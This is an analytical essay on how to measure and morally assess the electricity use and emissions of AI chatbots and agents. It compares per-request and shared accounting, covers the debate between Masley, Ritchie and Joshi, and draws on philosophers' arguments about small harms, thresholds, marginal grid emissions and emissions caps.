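Nobody outside the companies can turn this list into percentages. The IEA points out that no company that has published its energy per prompt has said how it will divide its planned capacity among training, video, agents and business customers. Nor have these companies said how energy per request will change as agents become common. For now, researchers can only subtract a rough estimate for chat from a modelled total. Gilbert suggests that governments may have to require AI companies to report their electricity and water use.

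### Two ways to assign the remainder to users

A person's footprint can be either the energy their own requests use or a share of all the energy the industry uses. For a light user, the two results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The table assumes ten short messages a day, a billion AI users and a world population of 8.2 billion.

| What the footprint includes | Calculation | Electricity per person per year |
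|---|---|---|
| Requests only | 10 messages a day at 0.3 Wh | 1.1 kWh |
| Requests and a share of model development | 10 messages a day at 0.6 Wh | 2.2 kWh |
| Equal share of AI-focused data centres | 150 TWh ÷ 1 billion users | 150 kWh |
| Equal share of all data centres | 485 TWh ÷ 8.2 billion people | 59 kWh |

Nearly all of the jump from the light user's 1.1 kWh to 150 kWh comes from spreading other AI work evenly across users, so that someone who asks a chatbot for recipes is assigned part of the electricity used by a programmer's agents and an advertiser's targeting system. Including development only doubles the light user's figure, to 2.2 kWh, although people who think chat estimates are misleadingly low often blame the omission of training. Even 150 kWh is about 1.4% of an average American household's electricity.

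An equal split is only one way to share out the total. Splitting it by tokens used would assign most of it to people and firms that use agents. Splitting it by spending would assign nothing to people who use free chatbots, even though their messages use electricity.

Dividing the whole total equally among users gives shares that add up to it, so this method suits the question of how responsibility for the industry's energy use might be shared. It is a poor guide to what any of those people could save. Ending all chat prompts would directly save about 3.65 TWh on the IEA's generous assumptions, and those prompts don't account for the other 146 TWh or so used by AI-focused sites. If half of the billion users left and the companies carried on with all their other work, each remaining user's equal share would rise from 150 to almost 300 kWh, although those users had changed nothing.

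Counting only the requests gives a reasonable estimate of the energy that a particular use takes, but adding up everyone's requests leaves out research, failed training runs and models that are never released to the public. Whether companies would do less of that work if people used AI less depends on how they make investment decisions, which neither calculation includes.

Both methods also need a rule for assigning electricity when computing serves more than one party. When a video site's AI chooses an advertisement, the electricity could be assigned to the viewer, the advertiser or the site. When a company trains its next model, it uses electricity this year for people who may not become customers until next year. An accountant can assign that electricity to today's users or future ones, but counting it for both would make the footprints add up to more than the industry used.

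## Does multiplying a small footprint by a billion users change the verdict?

Multiplying a small footprint by a billion users gives a large number of tonnes, but AI's share of those users' emissions stays the same. If chatbots cause 0.002% of each user's emissions, they also cause 0.002% of the users' combined emissions. The verdict changes when the footprint per user is no longer small, as with people who run agents all day, or when the harm depends on something other than a share of the world total, such as the capacity of a local grid.

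### What the two sides argue

Andy Masley makes the best-known case for ignoring chatbot footprints in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. Masley, a former physics teacher, estimates that a prompt causes 0.28 g of CO2, counting training, hardware, idle chips and data transmission. An average American emits about 150,000 times as much in a day. He calculates that a hundred prompts emit less than making coffee or ironing clothes. His main concern is how climate campaigns use people's attention. Only 23% of Americans say they have thought a lot about climate change, so a campaign may get one chance to reach someone, and he would rather use it to talk about clean power, electric cars or flights.

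Hannah Ritchie checked Masley's assumptions, agreed with him and stopped feeling guilty about her own use. But she calls AI's total energy demand a problem, about as big as electrifying cars or heating. Masley also separates individual use from total demand. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, he predicts that AI will soon be a gigantic part of the energy grid and says AI companies need far more regulation. MIT Technology Review had complained that tallies of AI's energy use "short-circuit the conversation" because people use them to scold individuals or point to bigger polluters. Masley replied that people can correct a false belief about chatbots and plan for AI's growth at the same time.

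Ketan Joshi accepts that skipping a query saves almost nothing, but he objects to judging the industry by that fact. He argues that per-query figures direct attention to users and away from the companies' total energy use, and he compares them to the personal carbon footprint, which oil companies popularised. He boycotts generative AI and encourages others to do the same, as a refusal to support the industry rather than a way to save a few grams of carbon.

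Some critics refuse to separate personal use from the wider computing system. They argue that personal use is part of that system and helps pay for it, so criticism of the system applies to personal use too. A reader of Ritchie's post compared chatbots to fast fashion, where each purchase does little damage but all of them together do a lot, and each one also encourages companies to produce more. Whether one person's use encourages more production is a separate question from how large that use is.

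The two sides also disagree about how much blame users get. Masley has seen people shamed for using chatbots in almost every online community he knows, while Joshi could not find one climate organisation that campaigns against individual queries. Both may be right, because a belief can spread without an organisation behind it. But if Joshi is right, the climate movement is wasting less effort on chatbots than Masley fears. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* also opposes blaming users, but because it takes pressure off companies and governments.

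### Why the share stays the same

Years before ChatGPT existed, the physicist David MacKay answered the claim that small amounts add up. "If everyone does a little, we'll achieve only a little," he wrote in *Sustainable Energy*, a book about how Britain could stop using fossil fuels. His chapter *Every BIG helps* describes a common way to make a small saving sound impressive, which is to multiply it by the population and compare the result with something unrelated. A Conservative Party report had warned that Britain's 25 million phone chargers, if left on, would use enough electricity for 66,000 homes. But about 25 million homes would have to switch off their chargers to save that electricity, and 66,000 is only a quarter of 1% of 25 million. The chargers' share of household electricity is therefore a quarter of 1%, whether it is measured for one home or for all of them.

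The general proof takes one line. Let F be a person's total emissions in a year and s the share of them that AI causes, so that the person's AI emissions are s × F. For a group of n people:

> AI's share of the group's emissions = (s₁F₁ + s₂F₂ + … + sₙFₙ) ÷ (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

This is the average of the individual shares, weighted by each person's total emissions. It can't be higher than the highest individual share or lower than the lowest. If everyone has the same share s, the F terms cancel and the group's share is also s, whether the group has ten members or a billion.

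At Google's figure of 0.03 g per prompt, someone who sends ten prompts a day emits about 110 g a year from them, or 0.002% of a 5-tonne footprint. A billion such people would emit about 110,000 tonnes from their prompts and 5 billion tonnes in total, so the share is still 0.002%. With Masley's more inclusive figure of 0.28 g, the prompts would emit about 1 kg a year per person and a million tonnes for the billion people, or 0.02% in both cases.

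Masley makes an arithmetic error in his own check of this result. He says that 100 prompts a day add 0.007% to a person's emissions, while all AI causes 0.07% of the world's, and he gives several reasons for the tenfold gap. But by his own figures, 100 prompts emit 28 g, which is 0.07% of an American's daily emissions, so the gap does not exist. The two percentages match by coincidence, because the proof links chat's share of each person's emissions to chat's share of everyone's, while the world figure for AI also includes advertising systems, research and everything else that runs on AI chips.

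### Heavy users and AI that nobody chose

Masley infers that an activity's share of one person's emissions is probably close to its share of the world's. This works only if that person is near the average, and a typical person can be far from it. Suppose that, at the US grid's average carbon intensity, 99 of every 100 people are light users who emit 0.4 kg a year from AI, and the other is a heavy agent user who emits 370 kg. Everyone has a 5-tonne footprint. AI then causes 0.008% of a light user's emissions but 0.08% of the group's, and the heavy user produces nine tenths of the group's AI emissions.

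Masley also argues that chatbots can hardly raise anyone's footprint because reading takes time. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, he calculates that 1,000 replies of 100 words would take six and a half hours to read and would add about 1% to a person's daily emissions. During those hours the reader isn't driving or shopping. The argument is good for chat, but it doesn't apply to agents, which keep working while the user does something else.

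People also trigger AI computing without asking for it, and Ritchie suspects that such uses, from search summaries to translation, take the largest share of AI's electricity. If a footprint leaves these out, multiplying it by a billion shows only that typed prompts are a small part of the total. Masley gives two estimates for all AI in 2024, 0.07% and 0.11% of world emissions. Both are small, but 30 to 50 times the 0.002% for ten prompts a day.

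Companies decide how much of this background computing to do. Joshi compares them to a water supplier that leaves thousands of taps open to raise its delivery figures. He assumes, without showing it, that the output is mostly waste, but some people want a search summary or a translation. He is right, though, that sending fewer prompts would not turn these features off.

### From 3 Wh to 3 kWh a day

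Growth can change the verdict because the share argument describes AI use at one moment. Suppose 1.2 billion people use AI. Each person might use 3 Wh a day, enough for about ten short messages, or 3 kWh a day, which is Zeke Hausfather's estimate of his own average use with agents. The table compares both cases with the world's electricity use in 2025, which averaged 9.6 kWh per person per day, including industry and services.

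| | 3 Wh a day | 3 kWh a day |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per user per year | 1.1 kWh | 1,100 kWh |
| Electricity for all users per year | 1.3 TWh | 1,300 TWh |
| Compared with all data centres in 2025 | 0.3% | 2.7 times as much |
| Share of an average person's electricity | 0.03% | 31% |
| Share of the world's electricity | 0.005% | 4.6% |

Both columns have the same number of users. The total becomes alarming in the right-hand column because each person's use has grown a thousandfold, which would be just as obvious from a single person's footprint. The last two rows illustrate the weighted average. AI would take 31% of an average user's electricity but only 4.6% of the world's, because the other seven billion people would not use AI.

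Much simpler agents could produce a similar total, even though nobody expects 1.2 billion people to work like Hausfather soon. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a scenario in which a billion people have ten agents each, and each agent makes 1,000 requests a day at 0.2 Wh per request. That would use 2 kWh per person per day, or 2 TWh a day in total, compared with world electricity use of about 80 TWh a day. The ITU thinks even this might be too low, since people could have more than ten agents.

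The scenario's weakest assumption is that energy per request stays constant. Masley estimates that the same output needs about a fifth as much energy each year as the year before, so after three years it would need about 1%. If that continued and people's habits stayed the same, 3 kWh a day would fall to about 24 Wh over those three years. But use is growing. If the electricity use of AI-focused data centres kept growing at its 2025 rate of 50% a year, it would reach 1,300 TWh in a little over five years, while the IEA's central projection for 2030 is about 465 TWh. Even a very low footprint today is therefore weak evidence of how much energy AI will use in ten years.

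### Limits that apply in one place

The proof holds only if both totals cover the same people. On a local grid they don't, because a data centre uses one area's electricity to serve customers elsewhere. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Irish people's own prompts can't explain Ireland's share.

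MacKay acknowledged that many small contributions make a big difference if they all go to one place, as when a million people each give £10 to the same accident victim. He thought energy use was different because everyone uses energy, so a small change by each person remains a small change overall. That is true of the climate, which responds to total emissions wherever they occur, but not of a substation, an aquifer or the air near a power plant.

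Masley makes the same distinction with an imaginary national microwave that heats all of America's food in one building. It would use about 25 GWh a day, as much as Seattle, and people would call it an outrage, although it would use no more electricity than the microwaves already in the country's kitchens. The example is a good reply to people who wrongly assume that a visible building adds a new burden on the climate. But the host city would still need new power lines. Masley accepts this and thinks the remedy is local regulation, because even a large boycott would barely change how much electricity one site uses.

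The evidence of local harm in Memphis is mixed. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which campaigns against pollution, estimated that the turbines at xAI's data centre could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers found a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Masley cites a University of Memphis team that found the site's contribution minimal, and city tests that detected no change, though critics said the tests left out important pollutants. In July 2025 the county issued a permit that capped emissions at 87 tons a year. Masley calls the site an outlier among 5,400 American data centres, which is a reason not to judge the whole industry by it, but a low industry average doesn't reduce any harm to the people who live nearby.

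### Shares and carbon budgets

A share depends on what else is in the total. A heavy agent user's 370 kg is 2% of an average American's 18 tonnes but 7% of a 5-tonne footprint. Someone could halve AI's share by doubling everything else they emit. Joshi makes this objection when he says the right denominator can make even SUVs look acceptable.

An absolute measure counts tonnes of CO2, and the most important one for the climate is the carbon budget, the total that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. The budget covers emissions over many years because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere. A tonne from a data centre uses as much of the budget as a tonne from a cement works.

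World emissions have to fall to stay within an emissions budget, and a sector whose emissions don't fall with them becomes a larger share of the total. The IEA projects that data centres will emit 350 million tonnes a year in 2035. That would be 0.8% of the 41.6 billion tonnes that Masley gives for the world in 2024. The same amount would be 1.7% of world emissions if they had halved by 2035, and 8% if they had fallen by 90%.

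If every sector had to halve its emissions by 2035, data centres would need to cut theirs from about 175 million tonnes to 88 million. If they instead emitted the projected 350 million, other sectors would have to cut about 260 million tonnes more, equal to 0.6% of today's world emissions. That wouldn't decide whether the world meets a climate target, but it is far more than anyone could save by giving up chatbots.

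Even in total tonnes, emissions from chat prompts are small. Suppose the remaining carbon budget were 500 billion tonnes, a round number for illustration. Over 25 years, data centres emitting 350 million tonnes a year would use 1.75% of it. A billion people sending ten prompts a day at 0.03 g each would use about 0.0005%.

Joshi says he never gets an answer when he asks at what percentage data centres would become a problem. A carbon budget doesn't settle this, because it limits total emissions without determining who should cut. Masley proposes cutting where people can prevent the most emissions and where the emissions contribute least to quality of life. By his estimate, AI emitted about 2% as much as cement in 2024, so cutting cement's emissions by 2% would do as much good as shutting down all AI. The comparison is correct, but the world could reduce emissions from both, and data centres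 should be among the easier sectors to clean up because they run on electricity.

Many developers are making that harder. A sizable part of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States will have its own power plants, and nearly three quarters of that generation will burn natural gas, according to Hausfather's post on Skeptical Science. Masley argues that a new fossil-fuel plant is no worse than an old one burning the same amount of extra fuel. That is true for a single year's emissions, but over the life of a carbon budget a new plant can be worse if its owners keep it running for decades to recover their investment. Masley also reports that utilities in Georgia, Kansas and Virginia have delayed closing old fossil-fuel plants or proposed new gas plants as data centres have grown. This supports Joshi's complaint that new demand absorbs clean power that would otherwise have replaced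 coal and gas.

### Testing common comparisons

Most people meet these figures as comparisons with something familiar. Four questions help to decide whether a comparison is fair:

- Are both figures on the same scale, such as one person's year or the whole world's?
- Do they have the same boundary, meaning that they include the same stages and equipment?
- Is the other activity a real alternative, something the person might have done instead?
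- Do the two activities bring comparable benefits?

Google compared the electricity used by its median prompt to less than nine seconds of television. Both figures describe one person's brief use, but Google's leaves out the user's laptop, while the television's covers the screen itself. It would be fairer to include the laptop and compare an hour of chat with an hour of television, since someone might realistically choose between those. At Masley's reading speed, a person could get through about 150 short replies in an hour, which would take 37 Wh in the data centre. A 50-watt laptop would add 50 Wh, more than the AI itself. The total of 87 Wh is close to the roughly 100 Wh the television would use.

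A web search is an alternative to a prompt and often brings a similar benefit. Masley assumes 0.03 Wh for a search and 0.3 Wh for a prompt, which is consistent with the familiar claim that a chatbot uses ten times as much energy. Search is more efficient, but a large ratio doesn't by itself mean the difference matters. Replacing ten prompts a day with searches would save only about 1 kWh a year, and the searches might come with AI summaries anyway. Joshi makes a more extreme comparison, saying that doing a sum with a chatbot takes several million times as much energy as using a calculator. Masley answers that nobody worries about using the calculator app on a laptop, though it draws 300,000 times as much power as a pocket calculator.

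Comparing AI use with flights helps set priorities. Masley calculates that skipping a flight to Europe saves as much CO2 as 10 million prompts emit, or about 2,700 years of use at ten prompts a day. The gap is much smaller for agents. Hausfather estimated that his year of use emitted half as much as a return flight across the United States, but he counted only the flight's direct CO2. He says contrails and other effects would add at least 50% to the flight's impact, which would reduce his AI use to a third of the flight or less. Neither comparison measures whether the flight was worth taking. Hausfather flies east twice a year to see his ageing parents and doesn't worry about it.

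Comparisons can also mislead by combining very different uses. MIT Technology Review described someone who used 2.9 kWh to ask 15 questions, make ten images and generate three short videos. Masley calculated from the magazine's figures that the videos accounted for 98% of that energy, but a reader could easily conclude that the questions were the problem.

People can make AI's energy use look large or small by choosing what to compare it with. Data centres use about as much electricity as Germany generates, according to Our World in Data. That comparison helps show how many power stations they need, but people often repeat such comparisons as if they were about AI, which accounts for only about a third of the total. Germany also has some 84 million people, while data centres serve billions. Masley compares ChatGPT with a town instead, saying it used less energy in 2025 than Lexington, Massachusetts,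 which has 35,000 people.

Comparing AI with other uses of electricity in the same country avoids most of these problems. Ostrovsky estimates that air conditioning uses 12% of electricity in the United States, lighting 8%, and AI a few percent. All three figures cover the whole country over a year, but they don't show how fast each use is growing. The power that American data centres need has been doubling roughly every year.

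## Does one person's choice to use AI affect the total?

One person's choice to use AI probably raises total electricity use by something close to what that person's requests use. Its effect on emissions and climate damage is less certain because it depends on three further steps. The extra electricity has to come from a power station that emits CO2, those emissions have to add to the world's total instead of displacing someone else's, and the addition has to make climate change worse. Philosophers have argued mostly about the last step, using bandits, chickens and Sunday drives as examples, while engineers and economists have worked on the others.

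### Harms too small to notice

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 baked beans. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm doesn't vanish when people divide it into unnoticeable parts. He called this the principle of divisibility and limited it to harms that grow gradually. When an outcome depends on reaching a threshold, as in an election, one more contribution may have no effect.

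Derek Parfit took this further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Three of the mistakes are ignoring small chances, ignoring small effects and ignoring unnoticeable effects. Another is considering only the effects of a single act. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Parfit held that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

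The remaining mistake is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives an example in which five people save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. An equal share credits the fifth person with five lives, so he could justify staying with the group even when he could have left to save someone else. Likewise, dividing the electricity used by AI-focused data centres equally among AI users gives 150 kWh a year each, but this doesn't show what would change if one user stopped using AI.

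### Sunday drives and prompts

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the problem to climate change in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun, and found no defensible moral principle that makes it wrong. He argued that climate change will happen whether or not he drives, and that his drive couldn't cause it alone. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

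Someone can help cause a harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. If three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in still helps to kill that person. Sinnott-Armstrong argues in *It's Not My Fault* that the sixth person differs from someone who drives for fun on a Sunday because the sixth person intends harm and is doing something unusual. That reasoning would also excuse chatbot users, since more than a billion people use AI and hardly any of them want to warm the planet. But it is weak, because a person who joined in for the exercise, knowing that someone was in the car, would be just as responsible. People who use AI can likewise know that it causes emissions.

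Other philosophers have tried to measure the harm. John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. Kawall (2011) explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring* that this calculation assigns the American one two-billionth of the harm that two billion people will suffer over the next thousand years. In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, Avram Hiller used Nolt's estimate to calculate that each kilogram of CO2e causes an expected 0.43 hours of serious harm. At that rate, a 25-mile drive causes about six expected hours of harm, which Hiller compares to ruining someone's afternoon.

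Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, used a rough calculation by the climate scientist David Frame. An average person born in a rich country in 1950 emits about 800 tonnes of CO2 in a lifetime, and each year of those emissions shortens other people's lives by a day or two in total. Over an 80-year lifetime, that works out to 9 to 17 seconds of life lost per kilogram. The table applies both rates to the drive and to the annual emissions of the light chat user and the heavy agent user described earlier.

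| | Emissions | Serious harm, at Hiller's rate | Life lost, at Broome's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 25-mile Sunday drive | 14.1 kg | 6 hours | 2 to 4 minutes |
| A year of light chat use | 0.4 kg | 10 minutes | 3 to 7 seconds |
| A year of heavy agent use | 370 kg | 160 hours | 1 to 2 hours |

The two rates differ about a hundredfold, partly because Nolt counted suffering as well as death and looked a thousand years ahead. Broome has since raised his own estimate. In an abstract listed in Broome (2024), *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, he puts the loss from an average American's emissions at six or seven years of life if the world does little about climate change, and at about half a year if its response is moderately strong. So the harm one person's emissions do depends heavily on what everyone else does. Even at Hiller's rate, a year of light chat does less harm than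 burning the petrol for one mile of that Sunday drive.

Nolt's method looks like Parfit's mistake about shares, because it divides a total among the people who contributed to it. Hiller defends it by arguing that the average serves only as an estimate of the marginal effect, the harm that one more kilogram of emissions adds. That is reasonable if harm rises roughly in proportion to emissions, as Broome believes it does. Nobody knows where the thresholds for sudden damage lie, so each kilogram has a similar chance of crossing one.

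In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018), Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong still maintain that people are not morally required to refrain from reasonable amounts of emissions purely for pleasure. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) answers that if a large quantity of greenhouse gas does harm and a smaller quantity does not, some increment between them must make the difference.

Broome thinks people should cancel their emissions because it is unjust to harm others for one's own benefit, not because doing so is a good way to help people. A few hundred dollars of carbon offsets would cancel a rich person's annual emissions and save a day or two of life, while a tuberculosis charity could use the same money to give someone many more years. At the price he assumes, offsetting a year of heavy agent use would cost a few dollars, although cheap offsets often deliver less than their sellers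 promise. Sinnott-Armstrong and Broome agree that political action matters more than private restraint. But one signature on a petition rarely changes a government's decision, so anyone who dismisses one person's emissions as too small to matter has to explain why one person's political action is different.

### The threshold argument

Kagan argues that an act that almost certainly changes nothing can still have a significant expected effect. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25, so that every 25th purchase triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more, which is an expected effect of one chicken. The result is the same for any crate size, because if every N purchases trigger N units of supply, each purchase has an expected effect of N × 1/N, or one unit.

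Servers work in a similar way. Suppose an AI company installs a new block of servers for every 10 million requests a day, and each block uses 3,000 kWh a day however busy it is. The average is then 0.3 Wh per request. A new user who sends ten requests a day will probably not affect the number of blocks, but there is a one in a million chance that those ten requests will push demand over the next multiple of 10 million:

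> (10 ÷ 10,000,000) × 3,000 kWh = 0.003 kWh, or 3 Wh a day

That is exactly ten times the average per request.

Kagan adds the correction that one person's choice makes a difference when total demand ends up exactly at a threshold, regardless of who made the last request. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one customer had stayed at home. If he sells exactly 50, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the second crate. The expected effect is still one chicken per customer, but the actual effects don't add up to the number of chickens, because all 50 customers can each have made a difference of 25.

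Kagan uses similar reasoning on harms that seem to have no thresholds. In his version of a case from Parfit, a thousand people each control a switch that slightly increases the current through a victim, who can't feel any single increase. Kagan argues that the victim, if asked whether he is in pain, says "no" with no switches on and "yes" with all of them on, so his answer must change at some switch, though nobody knows which. Julia Nefsky objects that there may be no precise fact about where harm begins. Nye defends the expected-effect approach by arguing that it can be extended to cases with vague or imprecise chances.

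### Slack, growth and scarcity

The calculation assumes that people have no idea how close they are to a threshold. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that they often know enough to be sure they are nowhere near one. He imagines a seller who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells 14,000 to 16,000 and has the rest burned. The seller would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. A buyer who knows the sales history can be almost certain that one more purchase won't push sales above 18,000. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also have reliable slack, such as meat that passes its sell-by date.

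In the server example, the expected effect of the same ten requests changes with what the user knows:

| What the user knows | Chance of triggering a block | Expected extra electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how close demand is to a threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 Wh a day |
| Demand is steady and well below the next threshold | almost none | almost none |
| Demand will end up somewhere in the last million requests before a threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 30 Wh a day |
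| Chips are scarce, so the company can install only half a block each time | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 Wh a day |

Budolfson is right that the average effect and the expected effect can differ, and that pure reasoning can't show they are equal. But his T-shirt example depends on steady sales. Demand for AI is growing so fast that it keeps crossing the thresholds at which companies order more servers, and spare capacity doesn't prevent this. A company that always keeps 20% of its servers free must install five blocks of servers for every four that its users fill, so as demand grows it orders more blocks than it would without the spare capacity.

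One person's requests still add to the total when demand is growing quickly, even though the company would soon order the next block without them. Suppose demand grows by a million requests a day, so that the company adds a block every ten days. Ten extra requests a day bring each order forward by less than a second, and in that time the new block uses 30 Wh. This happens every ten days, so the average is again 3 Wh a day. Faster growth would bring each order forward by less time but make orders more frequent, and the two effects cancel.

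According to Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Budolfson makes a similar point about timing for the climate itself: if one car trip pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, somebody else's trip would have done so an instant later. Broome answers that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny change in timing could alter where a storm forms. Nefsky points out that such a change is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one. She finds it more convincing that emissions might peak exactly at a threshold, in which case one trip would matter, but she thinks this is very improbable. It is, but Kagan's calculation already multiplies that small probability by a very large harm. CO2 also stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so most of the warming from an extra kilogram will remain after the world stops adding more.

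Bakshi (2023) objects in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* that Broome's reasoning would also make it wrong to take an unnecessary breath, since people exhale CO2. This objection is weaker because breathing returns carbon that crops recently took from the air, so it adds almost nothing on balance, whereas burning gas to power a server adds carbon that had been underground.

Scarcity is a better reason to doubt that one person's use raises the total. While chip and memory factories are selling everything they can make, more demand can't put more servers into data centres straight away. An extra user may only make another customer wait or leave a research team with less computing time. The total then hardly changes until manufacturers respond to higher prices by building more factories, which takes years.

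Budolfson also applies his argument to household electricity. He says that switching off the lights changes the local voltage too little for power companies to measure, so they will generate as much as before. But a grid has no equivalent of unsold T-shirts, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Any extra energy a server uses has to be supplied. Automatic controls respond to the combined effect of millions of small changes, even though no operator sees any one of them. The extra electricity generated should therefore be close to the extra amount used, plus losses in the wires.

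Nefsky's wider objection is to what judging actions by their expected effects would imply for ordinary life. She describes Ms. Lavish, who has a heated indoor pool and a large SUV that she drives for fun, and Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. Two of their trips could cause the same emissions and bring the same pleasure. If the expected harm is too small to count, Lavish does nothing wrong, but if it is large enough to make her trip wrong, Green's is wrong too. Neither result seems right to Nefsky. She concludes that people need a view on which they are obliged to do their part but have some freedom in how they do it. On such a view, a person could keep using a chatbot and cut back on flights.

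In earlier work, Nefsky argued that people can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. An act can help if the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. This would give people a reason to join a boycott of AI even if no single member's absence would be noticed, provided the boycott had a real chance of success. The argument doesn't show how strong that reason is, and it also applies to campaigns for clean power, which could prevent more emissions.

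### Shares and changes in life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from mining to disposal. Its practitioners draw a distinction similar to the philosophers'. An attributional assessment assigns the product a share of existing emissions. A consequential assessment estimates how total emissions would change if people bought more or less of the product.

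Almost all published figures for AI are attributional, including Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt and the per-token factors that companies use in their carbon accounts. Attributional shares add up to the total if everyone uses the same rules, so they suit accounting. Consequential estimates don't have to add up, because several people's choices can each be necessary for the same increase, just as 50 of the butcher's customers can each be responsible for a whole crate. They also depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

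For a prompt that runs on servers already in place, the consequential figure is lower than the attributional one. Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt includes 0.02 Wh for idle machines, which would be idle anyway. Chips also draw some power while they wait, and adding one more request to a batch with room in it takes little extra energy. Google doesn't publish enough data to show how much lower the figure would be. The consequential figure also excludes the emissions from making the hardware, which are about a third of the 0.03 g that Google reports per prompt, and those from training the model.

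If the prompt is one of many that the person will send over several years, the provider's need for new servers becomes relevant, so Kagan's argument applies and the average, including hardware manufacture, is a fair estimate of the marginal effect. Training is different because companies train larger models to keep up with competitors and to attract customers and investors, not because they have gained a certain number of prompts.

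A paid subscription may affect the total more than the messages it pays for. Suppose a gigawatt of AI capacity costs 50 billion dollars, a round figure in line with industry estimates, and a company spends all of a 240-dollar annual subscription on expansion. The money would buy 4.8 watts of capacity, which could use up to 42 kWh a year for as long as the equipment ran. Ten short messages a day use 1.1 kWh a year.

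The real effect could be much smaller, because subscriptions also pay for staff, existing electricity bills and debts. It could also be larger, because investors who see subscriptions growing may put in more money than the subscribers do. While chips are scarce, one company's expansion may reduce another's. And a person who cancels will probably spend the 240 dollars on something else that takes energy to produce. No published study has established which of these effects is largest, but a boycott is more likely to slow construction by reducing revenue than by saving the energy that messages use. When someone stops using a free chatbot, the company loses some advertising and has one fewer user to report, but it also saves money.

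### Marginal and average electricity

The carbon intensity of the extra electricity can also differ from the average. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually generate all they can regardless of demand, so when a data centre draws more power, a plant with spare capacity has to supply it. In many places that plant burns gas. On a grid that gets 80% of its electricity from nuclear and hydropower and 20% from gas, average emissions might be about 86 g/kWh, but an extra kilowatt-hour from a gas plant causes about 430 g.

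The table compares emissions from several possible sources of the 1,100 kWh of electricity that a heavy agent user consumes in a year. The gas and coal figures are typical values for the plants' direct emissions.

| Source of the extra electricity | Carbon intensity | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average US mix | 341 g/kWh | 370 kg |
| Existing gas plant with spare capacity | about 430 g/kWh | 470 kg |
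| Existing coal plant with spare capacity | about 1,000 g/kWh | 1,100 kg |
| Wind or solar power that would otherwise go to waste | almost zero | almost zero |

The power source that meets extra demand changes from hour to hour, so moving a flexible job such as training from a calm evening to a windy night can cut emissions even if the job uses the same amount of electricity. Someone using a chatbot usually can't choose the hour or the data centre.

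These short-run effects assume that the existing power stations stay the same. The long-run marginal rate also includes the effect of plants that companies build or close because of new demand. It could be well below the grid average if a data centre leads to a new solar farm with batteries, or well above it if it leads to a new gas plant. A company's contract for clean power reduces its marginal emissions only if it leads to generation that wouldn't otherwise exist. Buying the output of an old hydroelectric dam mostly changes which company can claim its clean power.

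Marginal rates are not suitable for dividing total emissions among customers. If every customer on the mostly nuclear and hydro grid reported emissions at 430 g/kWh, the reported total would be five times what the power stations emitted.

### When a cap fixes total emissions

Hiller concedes that a choice that made no difference to the world's total emissions would be permissible as far as its consequences go. A binding emissions cap could create that situation. The EU Emissions Trading System caps emissions from power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe. The EU issues a limited number of allowances each year, and that number falls over time. Companies have to surrender one allowance for every tonne of CO2e they emit, and they can trade allowances or save them for later.

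Suppose a new data centre in Frankfurt causes German gas plants to emit another 100,000 tonnes a year. Their owners have to buy 100,000 more allowances. This raises the price slightly, so elsewhere in Europe a cement works improves its kilns or a coal plant runs for fewer hours. The data centre's attributional footprint is 100,000 tonnes, but its consequential effect on emissions under the cap is zero. Other companies and their customers bear part of the cost through higher prices. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place makes the surface rise in another. Similarly, if Germans gave up chatbots, the allowances this freed would let someone else emit more.

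Allowances have to be scarce for this to happen. After the 2008 financial crisis, European industry produced less and companies accumulated a huge surplus of allowances, which kept prices low for years. The EU then set up a reserve that withdraws allowances from the market when too many are in circulation, and in 2023 it began cancelling allowances held in the reserve above a limit. The cap therefore depends partly on demand. If powering data centres uses up allowances that would otherwise have been cancelled, it adds to total emissions. Using less electricity at the right time can lower total emissions permanently. The size of the effect depends on the year and on how far ahead companies plan.

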